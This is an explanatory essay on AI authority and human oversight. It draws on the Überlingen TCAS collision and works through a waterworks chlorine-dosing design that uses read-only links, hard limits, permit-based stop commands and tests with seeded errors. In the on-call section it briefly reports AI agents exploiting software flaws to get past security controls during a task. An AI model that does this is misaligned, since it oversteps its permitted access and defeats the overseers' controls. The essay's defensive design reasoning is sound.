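On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft approached each other at right angles near Überlingen, in southern Germany, both at about 36,000 feet. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, one controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict warning from the controller's screen and cut off the main telephone system. He was also moving between two workstations to deal with a delayed Airbus.

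Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and warns crews of a possible collision. Its traffic advisories alert a crew to another aircraft, and its resolution advisories specify a manoeuvre, such as "climb" or "descend".

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller begins an order to descend | |
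| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" as the crew starts down | TCAS issues "descend", and the captain complies |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order | |
| 22 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports the descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" | |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. "Descend?" the copilot asked. The discussion ended when the controller gave a second order, which also misstated which side the other aircraft was on. All 69 people on the Tupolev and both Boeing pilots died.

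The investigators named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew descended against the TCAS advisory. They assumed the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The pilots had conflicting instructions, and their documents did not clearly rank one above the other.

The guidance for pilots could support following either TCAS or air traffic control when the two disagreed. The Tupolev's flight manual listed the response to "climb" as a "Recommendation to the crew" and treated air traffic control as the main protection against collision, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre against an advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, yet told pilots to follow its advisories in a conflict. International operating procedures left pilots full authority to choose, while a 1997 international training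 document told them to follow the advisory.

### Why both crews have to obey

TCAS recalculates every second how soon two aircraft will be closest to each other. At high altitude, it can issue a traffic advisory 48 seconds before that point and a resolution advisory 35 seconds before. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate their resolution advisories so that one crew climbs and the other descends. At Überlingen, the Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so it received the advisory to descend.

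A simplified calculation shows what happens when only one crew obeys. Suppose both aircraft start at the same height. Each crew takes five seconds to react, then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute for the remaining 30 seconds, so each aircraft moves 750 feet.

| First aircraft (advised to climb) | Second aircraft (advised to descend) | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs | Descends | 1,500 feet |
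| Stays level | Descends | 750 feet |
| Descends | Stays level | 750 feet |
| Descends | Descends | 0 |

The last row describes what happened at Überlingen. The row above it suggests that obeying TCAS is not always safer. When the aircraft collided, the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its original height. If the Boeing crew had also ignored TCAS and stayed level, the aircraft would probably have missed each other by more than the 1,000 feet that the rules required. The Boeing crew responded correctly, but this did not prevent the collision because the Tupolev crew did the opposite of what TCAS advised.

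TCAS could reverse both advisories if a crew moved the wrong way. But to prevent frequent reversals, its logic first required the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two aircraft descended at almost the same rate and stayed too close together for a reversal.

### From advice to rule

In January 2001, two wide-bodied aircraft nearly collided over Japan, and passengers and crew were injured. As at Überlingen, a controller's instruction conflicted with an advisory, and a crew flew against the advisory. The Japanese investigators' report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

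That August, ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, sent its member states a letter titled *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002). ACAS is ICAO's name for collision avoidance systems such as TCAS. The letter asked states to stress the importance of following a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction. The controller may not know that TCAS has issued one. An attached training document adds that a crew that fails to respond restricts the other aircraft's choices, leaving it less well protected than if the first aircraft had carried no such system.

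ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) reports that states widely supported stricter procedures. ICAO's amended text requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and forbids them to manoeuvre against it. Warnings of a stall, windshear or approaching ground still take precedence. A traffic advisory alone does not justify a manoeuvre, so two messages from the same equipment have very different authority.

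The British version of the rule, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, also covers the controller. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller also stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre, and resumes that responsibility after acknowledging that the crew has returned, or is returning, to its clearance. Pilots must deviate no further than the advisory requires.

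Resolution advisories are advice only in name, because the rule governing them specifies whose instruction prevails, for how long, and who is responsible during that time.

### Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre

A clear rule does not guarantee that people will follow it. In a study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar recordings from core European airspace to check how pilots responded to resolution advisories. They found that pilots often did not fly them correctly, and that some aircraft were flying every day with TCAS out of service or in a mode that gives only traffic advisories.

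Airbus had already developed a function that lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, which Airbus (2023) presents as a way to avoid excessive or incorrect reactions by crews. If the autopilot is on, it flies the manoeuvre unless the pilot overrides it, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A pilot flying by hand gets guidance on the display. Flight International reported the function's European certification for the A380. Airbus has fitted it to A330s built since April 2012 and A320-family aircraft built since February 2017, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*.

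People still have a role. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, wanted pilots to be able to fly the manoeuvre themselves. IFATCA, the controllers' federation, advises pilots to leave the autopilot connected and monitor it closely.

The United States began requiring TCAS on larger airliners in 1993, a decade before the international procedures became stricter, and automatic manoeuvres came later still. Regulators therefore had years of evidence from real flights before they let the system act before the pilot did. A waterworks that connects a new model directly to its pumps has no comparable evidence.

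### What made the grant defensible

TCAS has the narrow task of choosing from a short list of vertical manoeuvres, and it gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet. A general-purpose AI adviser might recommend a chlorine dose, a maintenance job and a change to the staff rota in one reply. A plant could still make one kind of output binding, such as dose changes of up to 0.2 milligrams per litre, but the adviser's success with doses would not be a reason to make its rota changes binding too.

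TCAS logic is also fixed enough to test. After the Überlingen collision, investigators recovered data from the Tupolev's TCAS computer, compared the advisories with the published rules and found no malfunction. A language model may respond differently when someone rewords the same readings, and its supplier may replace it with a new version. Tests of the old version then provide little evidence about the new one. Fixed logic can still have gaps, as the missing reversal at Überlingen showed, but engineers can find the exact condition responsible and debate whether to change it.

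The strongest reason to require people to follow an automated advisory is lack of time. TCAS is designed on the assumption that a pilot will respond within five seconds, or two and a half if the advisory is strengthened. The Überlingen aircraft were closing at more than 700 knots in the dark, and the investigators concluded that neither crew could have judged the other's path by eye soon enough to avoid a collision. Operators at the waterworks usually have time to take a hand sample before they change the dose. They may have only minutes if a chlorine pump fails, but a switch that starts a standby pump is easier to test than a general-purpose model.

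Coordination gives pilots a reason to obey TCAS even when they think they know better, because the other crew is relying on them. Most advice doesn't involve anyone else in this way. An operator who keeps the dose at 2.0, for example, does not make another plant's recommendation dangerous. That could change if AI agents at several plants managed one reservoir, since an override at one plant might upset a plan the others were still following. The agents would then need a way to notify each other of overrides. TCAS had no way to notify the other aircraft when a pilot flew the wrong way.

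Training also made a difference. The Boeing's captain had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator a week before the accident. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a course on the system but had no simulator practice and no experience of real advisories. Simulator practice with TCAS teaches pilots to comply at once, whereas operators who receive ordinary advice need practice in doubting it. If a plant shows binding instructions and ordinary advice on one screen, the same operators have to obey one and question the other, so the display should at least make the difference unmistakable.

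Speed and training are not enough by themselves. Patriot crews also had very little time and had learned to trust their system, but telling a friendly aircraft from a hostile missile is harder than choosing whether to climb or descend. A Patriot crew that confirms a wrong identification may also kill someone, whereas an aircrew that obeys an unnecessary TCAS advisory will usually gain or lose a few hundred feet.

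### Whether human review improves the result

Granting authority openly is more attractive if a human check makes decisions worse. The largest body of evidence for this is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, where the researchers work, combinations were more promising for creating content.

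Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so their result describes people working with much weaker systems than those of late 2026. Newer models are right more often, which leaves a reviewer fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to change wrongly. They also produce longer and more persuasive arguments, which could help a reviewer or mislead one. We can't tell from the old average which effect is larger.

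An invented example shows how a careful reviewer can lower accuracy. A model recommends 1,000 chlorine doses, of which 50 are wrong. An operator corrects 20 of the wrong ones but replaces 60 of the right ones with wrong doses. There are now

30 + 60 = 90 wrong doses,

compared with 50 if the plant had followed the model every time. Yet the operator may still be worth having. If each of the model's errors does ten units of harm because the dose is dangerously low, and each of the operator's errors does one unit because it wastes chlorine, then review reduces the harm from 500 units to 360. Before removing the operator, the plant would need to know which errors each of them makes as well as how many.

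Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because their mistakes differed and tended to cancel out. The result fits Berger and colleagues' finding that independent judgments beat ordinary advice. It supports using a person as a separate source of judgment, but offers little support for having someone glance at the AI's answer and click "approve".

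### AI agents as first responders

In 2026, software engineers had a similar argument about who should respond when a computer service fails. Most companies keep an engineer on call to answer alerts. Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that they do this because only people used to be able to investigate faults, and that AI agents now can. He wants agents to answer every alert, close false alarms, fix what they can, and call an engineer only when they are stuck. Tane is building a company around the idea, so he has a commercial interest in it.

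His strongest argument is about engineers' limited attention. Companies set alert thresholds high because waking an engineer is disruptive, so they miss small signs of trouble. An agent could check thousands of these signs without tiring. It would also send engineers fewer pointless alerts, so they might take the rest more seriously.

Under Tane's proposal, an agent would submit many of its fixes as proposed code changes, with evidence, for an engineer to accept or reject. But the agent could close an alert as a false alarm without an engineer's agreement. That may be the larger grant of authority, because a wrong fix will often cause visible trouble, while wrongly closing an alert makes it look as if nothing is wrong.

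Anthropic already uses its Claude model in a more limited version of this role, when the systems that automatically build and test its software fail. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that Claude wrote the first situation report in every recent incident that had one, typically within 15 minutes. In its example, Claude traced missing tests to a setting someone had turned on that morning. An engineer asked a colleague to reverse the setting, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. Claude had the authority to investigate and report, while people made the change. Everyone may still look where the first report points, so to know Claude's effective authority, the company would need to count how often those reports were wrong.

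Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to resolve many incidents but worries about the ones they can't. Tane assumes that an agent in difficulty will call a person. Hochstein fears that it will first try several repairs and make the fault worse. Engineers would then have to understand the original problem, the agent's changes and its behaviour, and might have to fight an agent that is still trying to help. He points to an incident in which AI agents at OpenAI exploited unknown software flaws to get past security controls while pursuing their task, which no reasonable colleague would have done.

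Hochstein is making a prediction and offers no count of such failures, but the prediction is plausible because an agent's authority to act is most dangerous when its diagnosis is wrong. TCAS avoids much of this problem by giving a brief instruction, then announcing "clear of conflict" and returning the aircraft to its crew and controller. An agent with broad permissions may have no equivalent signal that ends its authority.

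Tane suggests a cautious trial. A team picks its noisiest alert, gives an agent read-only access to the data, and for two weeks counts how often an engineer reaches a conclusion that the agent did not. This is a sensible start, but the noisiest alert is probably the easiest test to pass. If it goes off 100 times and only two of those alarms are real, an agent that dismisses every alert will be right 98 times. A better trial would include planted faults and have the engineer write down a diagnosis before seeing the agent's.

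### When advice should count as a decision

The case for open authority leads to a test similar to the EDPS's presumption of automation. If people rarely refuse a system's advice and refusals are unwelcome, the organisation should authorise the system and assess it as a decision-maker.

The test requires refusals to be both rare and unwelcome because neither condition is enough alone. Refusals may be rare because the advice is nearly always right, and operators may still catch the exceptions, as they did at Plant B. Stubborn operators may also refuse advice often even when their managers dislike it. When refusals are both rare and unwelcome, there is little reason to believe that the human decision protects anyone, and the organisation should have to show that it does.

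At the waterworks, assessment would mean running the model without corrections on past data and in a simulator, then counting the doses that would have been unsafe. The managers would also have to state the range of doses it may set, which alarms override it, who is responsible for its errors, and when its authority ends. They may find that the model is good enough to control the dose between 1.8 and 2.6 milligrams per litre in ordinary weather but not during a flood. Knowing this would be more useful than having a policy that the operator approves everything.

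Managers may treat authorisation as paperwork and approve the model because operators already accept every dose. That acceptance is not evidence that the doses are safe, so the assessment has to come before authorisation. If the model fails, the plant can't solve the problem by calling it advisory again, because it was already advisory when operators stopped refusing doses. Managers would have to withdraw the model or give operators the time, information and protection to refuse its doses.

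## Which limits to build into equipment and which to leave to people

A waterworks that keeps its model advisory still has to decide what will stop a bad recommendation. A limit suits equipment if engineers can state it in advance as a number and check it against a reading they trust. For example, a controller can refuse a chlorine dose of 24 milligrams per litre at any hour, without any information about the river. People should make the decisions that depend on evidence the software doesn't have, such as the river looking clear while the turbidity sensor reads 40.

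The rival explanations lead to different choices about which limits to build into equipment and which to leave to people. They differ on how far a plant can rely on a reviewer, how much useful action hard limits prevent, and who should decide when time is short.

### How far to rely on a reviewer

The busy students in Skitka's study mostly obeyed wrong instructions. Wrong advice had much less effect on the people in Berger and colleagues' data, and staff in Allegheny County resisted some wrong risk scores. These results favour relying on reviewers who have their own evidence, time to use it and freedom to refuse. They don't show which of these conditions matters most, because the studies differ in their tasks, participants and advice.

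The test proposed earlier for alarm lists could separate the causes if researchers ran it in a simulator and also varied the default, while still giving every operator the same wrong recommendations.

| What the researchers vary | What a large difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| The label names a model or a colleague | Deference to machines, if operators follow the model more; harm from lost labels, if they follow the colleague more |
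| The message appears among the alarms or in a separate panel | The list gives the advice its authority |
| The change waits for approval or goes ahead unless vetoed | The default matters, whatever operators think of the model |

Such a test can be small. If operators follow 40% of wrong recommendations under one arrangement and 20% under the other, about 80 wrong recommendations under each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The three variations make eight combinations, so 20 wrong recommendations in each, or 160 in all, would be enough for all three comparisons. Forty operators could each receive four, although the sample would need to be somewhat larger to account for repeated decisions by the same person.

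### What hard limits cost

Supporters of open authority object that rigid limits block good advice as well as bad. In the building-control trials, most of the commands the safety layer refused named a setpoint nobody had authorised, so refusal rates can exaggerate how much good advice is lost. SEAgent's rules hardly reduced the number of tasks it completed, but IsolateGPT completed noticeably fewer. The loss of good advice or completed tasks therefore seems to depend mostly on how well the limits fit the work.

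Before a plant switches on a limit, it can test the limit on past recommendations to see how many wrong and sound ones it would have stopped. At eight a day, 1,000 recommendations take about four months to collect. Suppose 50 of them were wrong, and the proposed range would have stopped 30 of the wrong ones and 20 sound ones. If the software discards whatever it stops, the plant loses 20 good doses. If it sends all 50 to a supervisor who needs ten minutes for each, the supervisor spends about eight hours on them over the four months. Many complaints about hard limits are about limits that give no one a way to approve a stopped recommendation.

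### When there is no time to ask

Urgency is a good reason to automate a response, but the contrast between TCAS and Patriot is evidence for using a simple device that engineers have tested rather than a general-purpose adviser.

Government guidance supports the same position. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advise that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They say it is unreliable and can invent data, and that it may be too slow for some control tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, recommends restricting AI agents to low-risk and non-sensitive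 tasks, which would rule out setting the chlorine dose for a town. Both documents are voluntary guidance based on expert judgement, and neither reports a trial of its recommendations.

To choose between a built-in limit and leaving the decision to a person, a plant could test an operator, the model and a fixed switch on the same simulated faults, then compare their response times, missed faults and unnecessary actions. Timing alone will often determine the choice. If a hand sample takes 12 minutes and the water reaches the first customer in 40, a person can decide, but if the water arrives in eight, the plant needs an automatic response. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends that designers or operators determine which actions need approval, so that an agent can't classify its own request as routine.

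### Read-only connections

A model with no write access to the controls cannot change a setpoint, whatever it produces. CISA recommends pushing data out of the control network for AI to use, without giving the AI a standing connection back in. In its worked example, a maintenance model has read-only access. The agency expects language models to run mainly on business networks, where they may use exported plant data.

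However, the isolation may exist only on the network drawing. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports attacks on hundreds of American water systems in at least 12 states. Much of the affected equipment was connected to the internet when it never should have been, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with unrelated systems. The operators may have believed their controls were isolated. A waterworks should therefore try to write a harmless test value to the controls from the model's computer, confirm that the attempt fails, and repeat the test whenever someone changes the network or adds a maintenance account.

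A read-only connection doesn't check what an operator types in by hand, so the controls also need limits of their own.

### Permitted ranges and rates of change

Suppose the chlorine controller accepts only doses between 1.6 and 3.0 milligrams per litre, whoever enters them. This blocks an out-of-range dose whether it comes from a misplaced decimal point or a bad model. But the range has to include every dose operators may legitimately need, so the controller still accepts a wide range of values from the model. A second, narrower range can apply to the model's advice alone. If the model produces a value outside 1.8 to 2.6, the range engineers have tested, the software shows "model outside its tested range" instead of a dose.

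The plant needs both a range and a limit on the rate of change. A range alone would still allow a sudden drop from 2.6 to 1.8, and a rate limit alone would allow drift, since ten hourly cuts of 0.1 take a milligram off the dose. The rate limit should also differ by direction, because too little chlorine becomes dangerous sooner than slightly too much. The controller might allow a rise of 0.5 in any hour but a fall of only 0.2. If it allowed only 0.2 either way, an urgent rise from 2.0 to 2.4 would take an hour to complete.

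These limits fail if the wrong person or program can alter them. If they are settings in the model's own software, a supplier's update could change both the advice and the limits. Engineers should put the outer range in the controller and set an end time whenever they widen it temporarily. CISA suggests that as a plant gains experience, it can move from fixed thresholds to software that detects unusual behaviour. Such software may catch subtler faults, but if it learns from the plant's records, it can come to classify a slow drift as normal, so the fixed limits should stay in place as a backstop.

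### Shutdown systems the adviser cannot write to

A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings a process to a safe state when the ordinary controls fail. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries, requires them to be independent enough that the ordinary controls can't compromise the safety function. The standard wasn't written with AI advisers in mind, but it is easy to extend to them, because an adviser should have no more access to the safety system than the ordinary controls have.

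The standard also limits the credit engineers may give a protective function in the ordinary control system to a tenfold reduction in risk. Engineers can therefore count a range check in the chlorine controller as stopping at most nine in ten dangerous events, however well it performs in testing.

At the waterworks, a separate analyser could measure the chlorine left in the treated water. If the reading stays below 0.5 milligrams per litre for five minutes, the safety system starts a standby pump, and if the reading doesn't recover, the system closes the outlet valve. The adviser may read these values but must not be able to change the threshold, the timer or the bypass. The bypass, which engineers use during maintenance, is easy to overlook, but a program that could switch it on could disable the protection without changing any limit.

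The safety system can also lose its independence from the model if both use the same analyser, because one fouled probe can then give both a wrong reading. Even separate analysers can both be wrong if a technician miscalibrates them on the same morning. Shutting down a waterworks is not automatically safe, because a town without water pressure can't fight fires, and dirty groundwater may seep into the pipes. The standby pump therefore comes first here and the valve second.

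### Expiry times and silence

Permission and advice both go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of stale "allow" decisions, which arise when a system checks permissions once at start-up and keeps relying on the result. At the waterworks, a supervisor might approve a dose of 2.4 during a storm at 22:00, and a scheduler might apply it at 04:00, after the river has cleared. The software should check both the approval and the readings when it applies the dose.

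The life of a message should depend on how quickly its evidence changes. If turbidity can move by 20 units an hour and a move of 10 would alter the recommended dose, the message should last

10 / 20 = 0.5 hours.

A computer with a slow clock could still accept a message after it has expired, so the receiving system should judge the message's age by a clock that the model can't set.

If nobody responds to a recommendation, the dose should stay the same. This prevents an unread message from taking effect as an order, but the existing dose is not always safe. In a flood, a dose of 2.0 may be too low, which is another reason to have a separate alarm for the danger.

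### Stopping tasks already in the queue

*A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, a November 2026 guest column in Water Online, points out that a simple off switch that closes the model's program does not stop work the model has already passed on. A dose change may be waiting in a scheduler, another agent may hold part of the job, and a contractor may have an email asking for a valve adjustment.

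One remedy is to give every AI task a permit number. Suppose all current tasks carry permit 41. When an operator presses stop at 03:00, the number in a protected register changes to 42. At 03:05, the scheduler releases a change to 1.9 that still carries 41. The program in front of the controller refuses the change because the numbers don't match. The operator doesn't need to know that the task existed, as long as every program that can act makes this check first.

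If a program can't reach the register, it has to refuse AI tasks; otherwise a network fault would let old tasks through. Operators then need a local way to set the dose by hand. The contractor's email carries no permit check, so someone has to telephone. The stop screen should list the tasks known to be outstanding and show which programs have confirmed the stop.

The stop command should halt the AI's tasks and leave the chlorine pump running at the last dose a person confirmed. It can't correct badly dosed water already in the plant's tank, so staff have to deal with that separately. If the tank holds 4,000 cubic metres and 1,000 leave every hour, the water may take about four hours to clear.

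Offices have the same problem with records. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) describes a survey of 25 technology and security leaders. None of the 19 with agents in production allowed high-risk actions without human involvement, but only four of the 25 had tested their response to an AI incident. Eleven acknowledged that they could not fully reconstruct what agents had done across systems. Restoring an agent doesn't reverse the transactions it has already started. The sample is small and covers businesses in general, but it suggests that organisations find it easier to add an approval step than to rehearse a failure. A waterworks could rehearse by leaving a harmless test task in the queue, pressing stop, and seeing whether the task runs.

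Restarting also needs care. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) calls for verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume ("super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI). The practices are voluntary and mainly concern organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. At the waterworks, staff should discard the old queue and rerun the model on fresh readings.

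### Running without the model

Any limit that can switch the model off depends on the plant being able to run without it. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI systems, and warns that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents thought their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The IT Nerd (2026) reports this figure in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, by way of the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report which argues that resilience should be a central aim of American AI security policy.

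Losing an adviser is a much smaller problem than losing all automation. The chlorine controller can still multiply the dose by the flow without the AI. The waterworks should fall back to that arrangement and reserve fully manual dosing for when the controller itself fails. Running one shift a month without the model would show whether operators can still choose a dose.

### The chlorine recommendation from start to finish

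At 02:10, heavy rain has made the river murky. The current dose is 2.0, and the model calculates a dose of 2.4 from exported data. The software confirms that 2.4 is within the model's tested range and creates a message with a provenance label.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Raise the dose from 2.0 to 2.4; plausible range 2.1 to 2.7 |
| Source | Dose model, version 12; no person has checked this |
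| Evidence | River turbidity 40 at 02:10; flow 1,000 cubic metres an hour |
| Reason for doubt | Turbidity sensor overdue for calibration |
| Not checked | Ammonia |
| What would change the advice | A hand sample below 25 would support staying at 2.0 |
| Authority ceiling | May prompt a check; may not change a setpoint |
| Permit and expiry | Permit 41; expires at 02:40 |
| If nobody answers | The dose stays at 2.0 |

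Two of these fields adapt ideas from *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), which argues that every consequential choice an agent makes should come with the condition that would have reversed it. The paper also describes a convention that requires an agent to name what it did not verify. Both give the operator something specific to test. For example, "turbidity is high" invites agreement on its own, but adding "below 25 would support 2.0" tells the operator which measurement could prove the advice wrong.

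The message appears silently in a panel separate from the alarms, as "Dose review, expires 02:40". When the operator opens it, the screen shows the readings and the warning about the sensor but hides the model's dose. The operator takes a hand sample, which reads 38, and enters that reading and their own dose, say 2.3. The screen shows the model's dose, 2.4, and the rest of the message only after the operator has entered both figures.

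The operator types the final dose at the pump's control screen and confirms it. There is no "accept" button, so entering 2.0, 2.3 or 2.4 takes the same number of steps. A short field records whether the dose is based on the hand sample, the model or both. The controller then applies its own range and rate limits. The log names the operator as the decision-maker and attaches the advice as evidence under the model's own identity, because CISA recommends keeping AI distinct from human users in the records.

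Nights rarely go this smoothly, so the design has to cover interruptions.

| Event | What happens to the advice | What happens to the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers by 02:40 | It closes as "expired, no decision" | Stays at 2.0 |
| A low-chlorine alarm sounds at 02:20 | The panel saves the entries and makes way; the expiry clock keeps running | Stays at 2.0 until the operator or the safety system acts |
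| The model withdraws the advice before the operator enters a dose | The screen removes 2.4 and gives the reason | Stays at 2.0 |
| The model withdraws the advice after the operator has entered 2.4 | The operator receives a note that the evidence has changed | Stays at 2.4 until the operator decides |
| Someone presses stop | Every message with permit 41 closes | Stays at the last confirmed value |

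In the fourth case, the operator also has to decide whether to return the dose to 2.0. Returning it automatically might look cautious, but it would let the model lower a setpoint just by withdrawing its advice.

After the alarm, the software restores the saved entries only if the message has not expired. If several messages in a row expire, the software should alert a supervisor that the operator may be overloaded, but it should not count them as refusals.

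### When a second check makes things worse

Two checks multiply their strength only if they fail independently. Suppose an automatic check misses 10% of bad recommendations, and an operator who examines the rest afresh misses 20%. The share that gets through both is

0.10 × 0.20 = 2%.

Now suppose the operator takes the check's approval as proof that the advice is sound, and misses 80% of the bad advice that reaches them. The share becomes

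0.10 × 0.80 = 8%.

The check works as well as before, but four times as much bad advice gets through. That 8% is still less than the 20% a careful operator would miss with no check. But if a weaker check missed 30% and operators trusted it as much, 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% would get through, and the plant would do better without it.

The operator's check can lose independence through a shared sensor as well as through trust. Suppose 100 of 1,000 bad recommendations pass the first check, and 50 of those result from a fouled sensor that the operator also relies on. The operator may miss all 50. Missing 20% of the other 50 adds 10 more, so 6% of the original 1,000 get through, even though the operator was as careful as ever. A hand sample helps because it doesn't depend on the sensor. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests having redundant agents validate each other's outputs, but two agents built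 on the same model and given the same readings may well share their mistakes.

Hiding the words "check passed" would reduce misplaced trust a little. But operators will soon work out that every message they see has passed the check, so they also need practice with bad advice that got through it.

### Testing with seeded errors

A plant can estimate how often operators follow bad advice by seeding known errors among ordinary recommendations. Suppose operators follow none of 60 seeded errors. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

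*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%.

The plant can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 5%. Dividing three by the number of seeds gives nearly the same answer. One followed error would raise the limit to just under 8%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 seeds without a failure. At one seed a week, 60 seeds take more than a year, so a plant that wants an answer sooner needs a simulator.

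The calculation assumes that decisions are independent and that the seeds resemble real errors. Suppose half the model's real errors are absurd doses and half are plausible ones, such as 1.9 when the correct dose is 2.3. If all 60 seeds are absurd, operators may catch every one and still follow 60% of the plausible errors. They would then follow 30% of all real errors, about six times the limit the test appeared to establish. Engineers should build seeds from past failures, including fouled sensors and missed ammonia, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. As in training, they should also mix in sound but surprising recommendations.

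Putting deliberate errors in the AI's advice at a live plant is risky, because an operator who believes one will enter it. Engineers could use only harmless errors, such as a small unnecessary increase in dose, but those are the least like the dangerous ones. A simulator is the better place to test low doses, even though people who know they are in a simulator are probably more careful than they would be on a quiet night shift.

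### Harmful advice inside the permitted range

The main objection to limits built into equipment is that they catch only extreme values. A dose of 1.9 is within every range in this design but could still be too low in a flood. Narrower limits would help only until they began to block doses that operators need.

Limits that change with conditions work better than fixed ones. The controller could raise its minimum dose from 1.6 to 2.2 whenever turbidity is above 25, using the higher of two sensor readings so that one fouled probe can't lower the minimum. The independent analyser adds protection because it measures the chlorine left in the water and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the right dose. But it responds only after some badly dosed water has entered the tank.

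Neither control catches a recommendation to do nothing when something is wrong but no reading has crossed a limit. "Keep the dose at 2.0" will nearly always pass a range check. Staff therefore need to take some hand samples on a fixed schedule, whether or not the model recommends it. CISA similarly recommends training staff to check AI output with alternative sensors, including their own senses. These measures reduce the danger but don't remove it. The operator remains responsible for what the limits can't express, so installing limits doesn't justify cutting the operator's time.

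### Forms filled in without thought

Filling in required fields can become a habit. An operator who has written "agree with model" on forty nights will write it on the forty-first, and the record will look complete even if the operator hasn't checked the model's output.

Lumbroso's partial answer is that a stated reason is useful if a second reader could use it to predict what the decision-maker would have done in different circumstances. A supervisor can compare "Would have stayed at 2.0 if the sample had been below 25" with what the operator did on a clearer night, but can't predict anything from "Agree with model". He also cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources they could check helped them tell the two apart.

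He offers little evidence for the method. He describes three of his own projects as illustrations, without a comparison group, and acknowledges that a skilled user might have had good results without it. An operator can paste a condition as easily as a reason, and a model can invent one. Still, a condition is more useful than an empty phrase because a test can show when it is false.

The form should ask for the hand sample and the operator's own dose, because measurements are harder to fake than opinions. If the sample reads exactly 38 on six nights running while the sensors move between 10 and 60, someone is probably copying the number. The form should leave out any field that nobody will use. Giving operators enough time for the work also helps, since copied entries may be a sign of an impossible schedule.

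### Ways round a slow gate

Staff will look for a shortcut if a control takes too long. In the design above, the hand sample and the entries might take 15 minutes. With eight recommendations a day, that is two hours, and an operator working alone will be tempted to invent the sample or ask a colleague for the supervisor's password. Managers are also tempted to take shortcuts. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an imaginary organisation that gives a purchasing agent broad access "to reduce friction", and an attacker later exploits that access.

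Little direct evidence shows how often operators bypass AI controls in plants. Some evasion is likely, because people disliked the designs that did most to reduce their reliance on wrong advice, and agents switched to more powerful tools after ordinary connection errors. Greig describes water systems with missing passwords, which shows how badly basic controls can lapse but not that slow procedures were the cause.

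The best response is to require the slow check only rarely. The waterworks could require a hand sample only for dose changes of more than 0.2, for any dose reduction when the water is murky, and when a sensor is overdue for calibration. If two of the eight daily recommendations meet those conditions, sampling takes half an hour a day instead of two hours. The other six still need the operator's own dose and a typed entry, which take about a minute.

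The design should also include an official fast route for emergencies. A supervisor could authorise a dose outside the usual range at the pump's own panel, under their own name, until the end of the shift. The outer safety system would stay in force, and an engineer would review the case the next day. The route is probably working as intended if staff use it twice a year, but weekly use means the range is too narrow or the gate is too slow, and the engineers should change the design before they discipline anyone.
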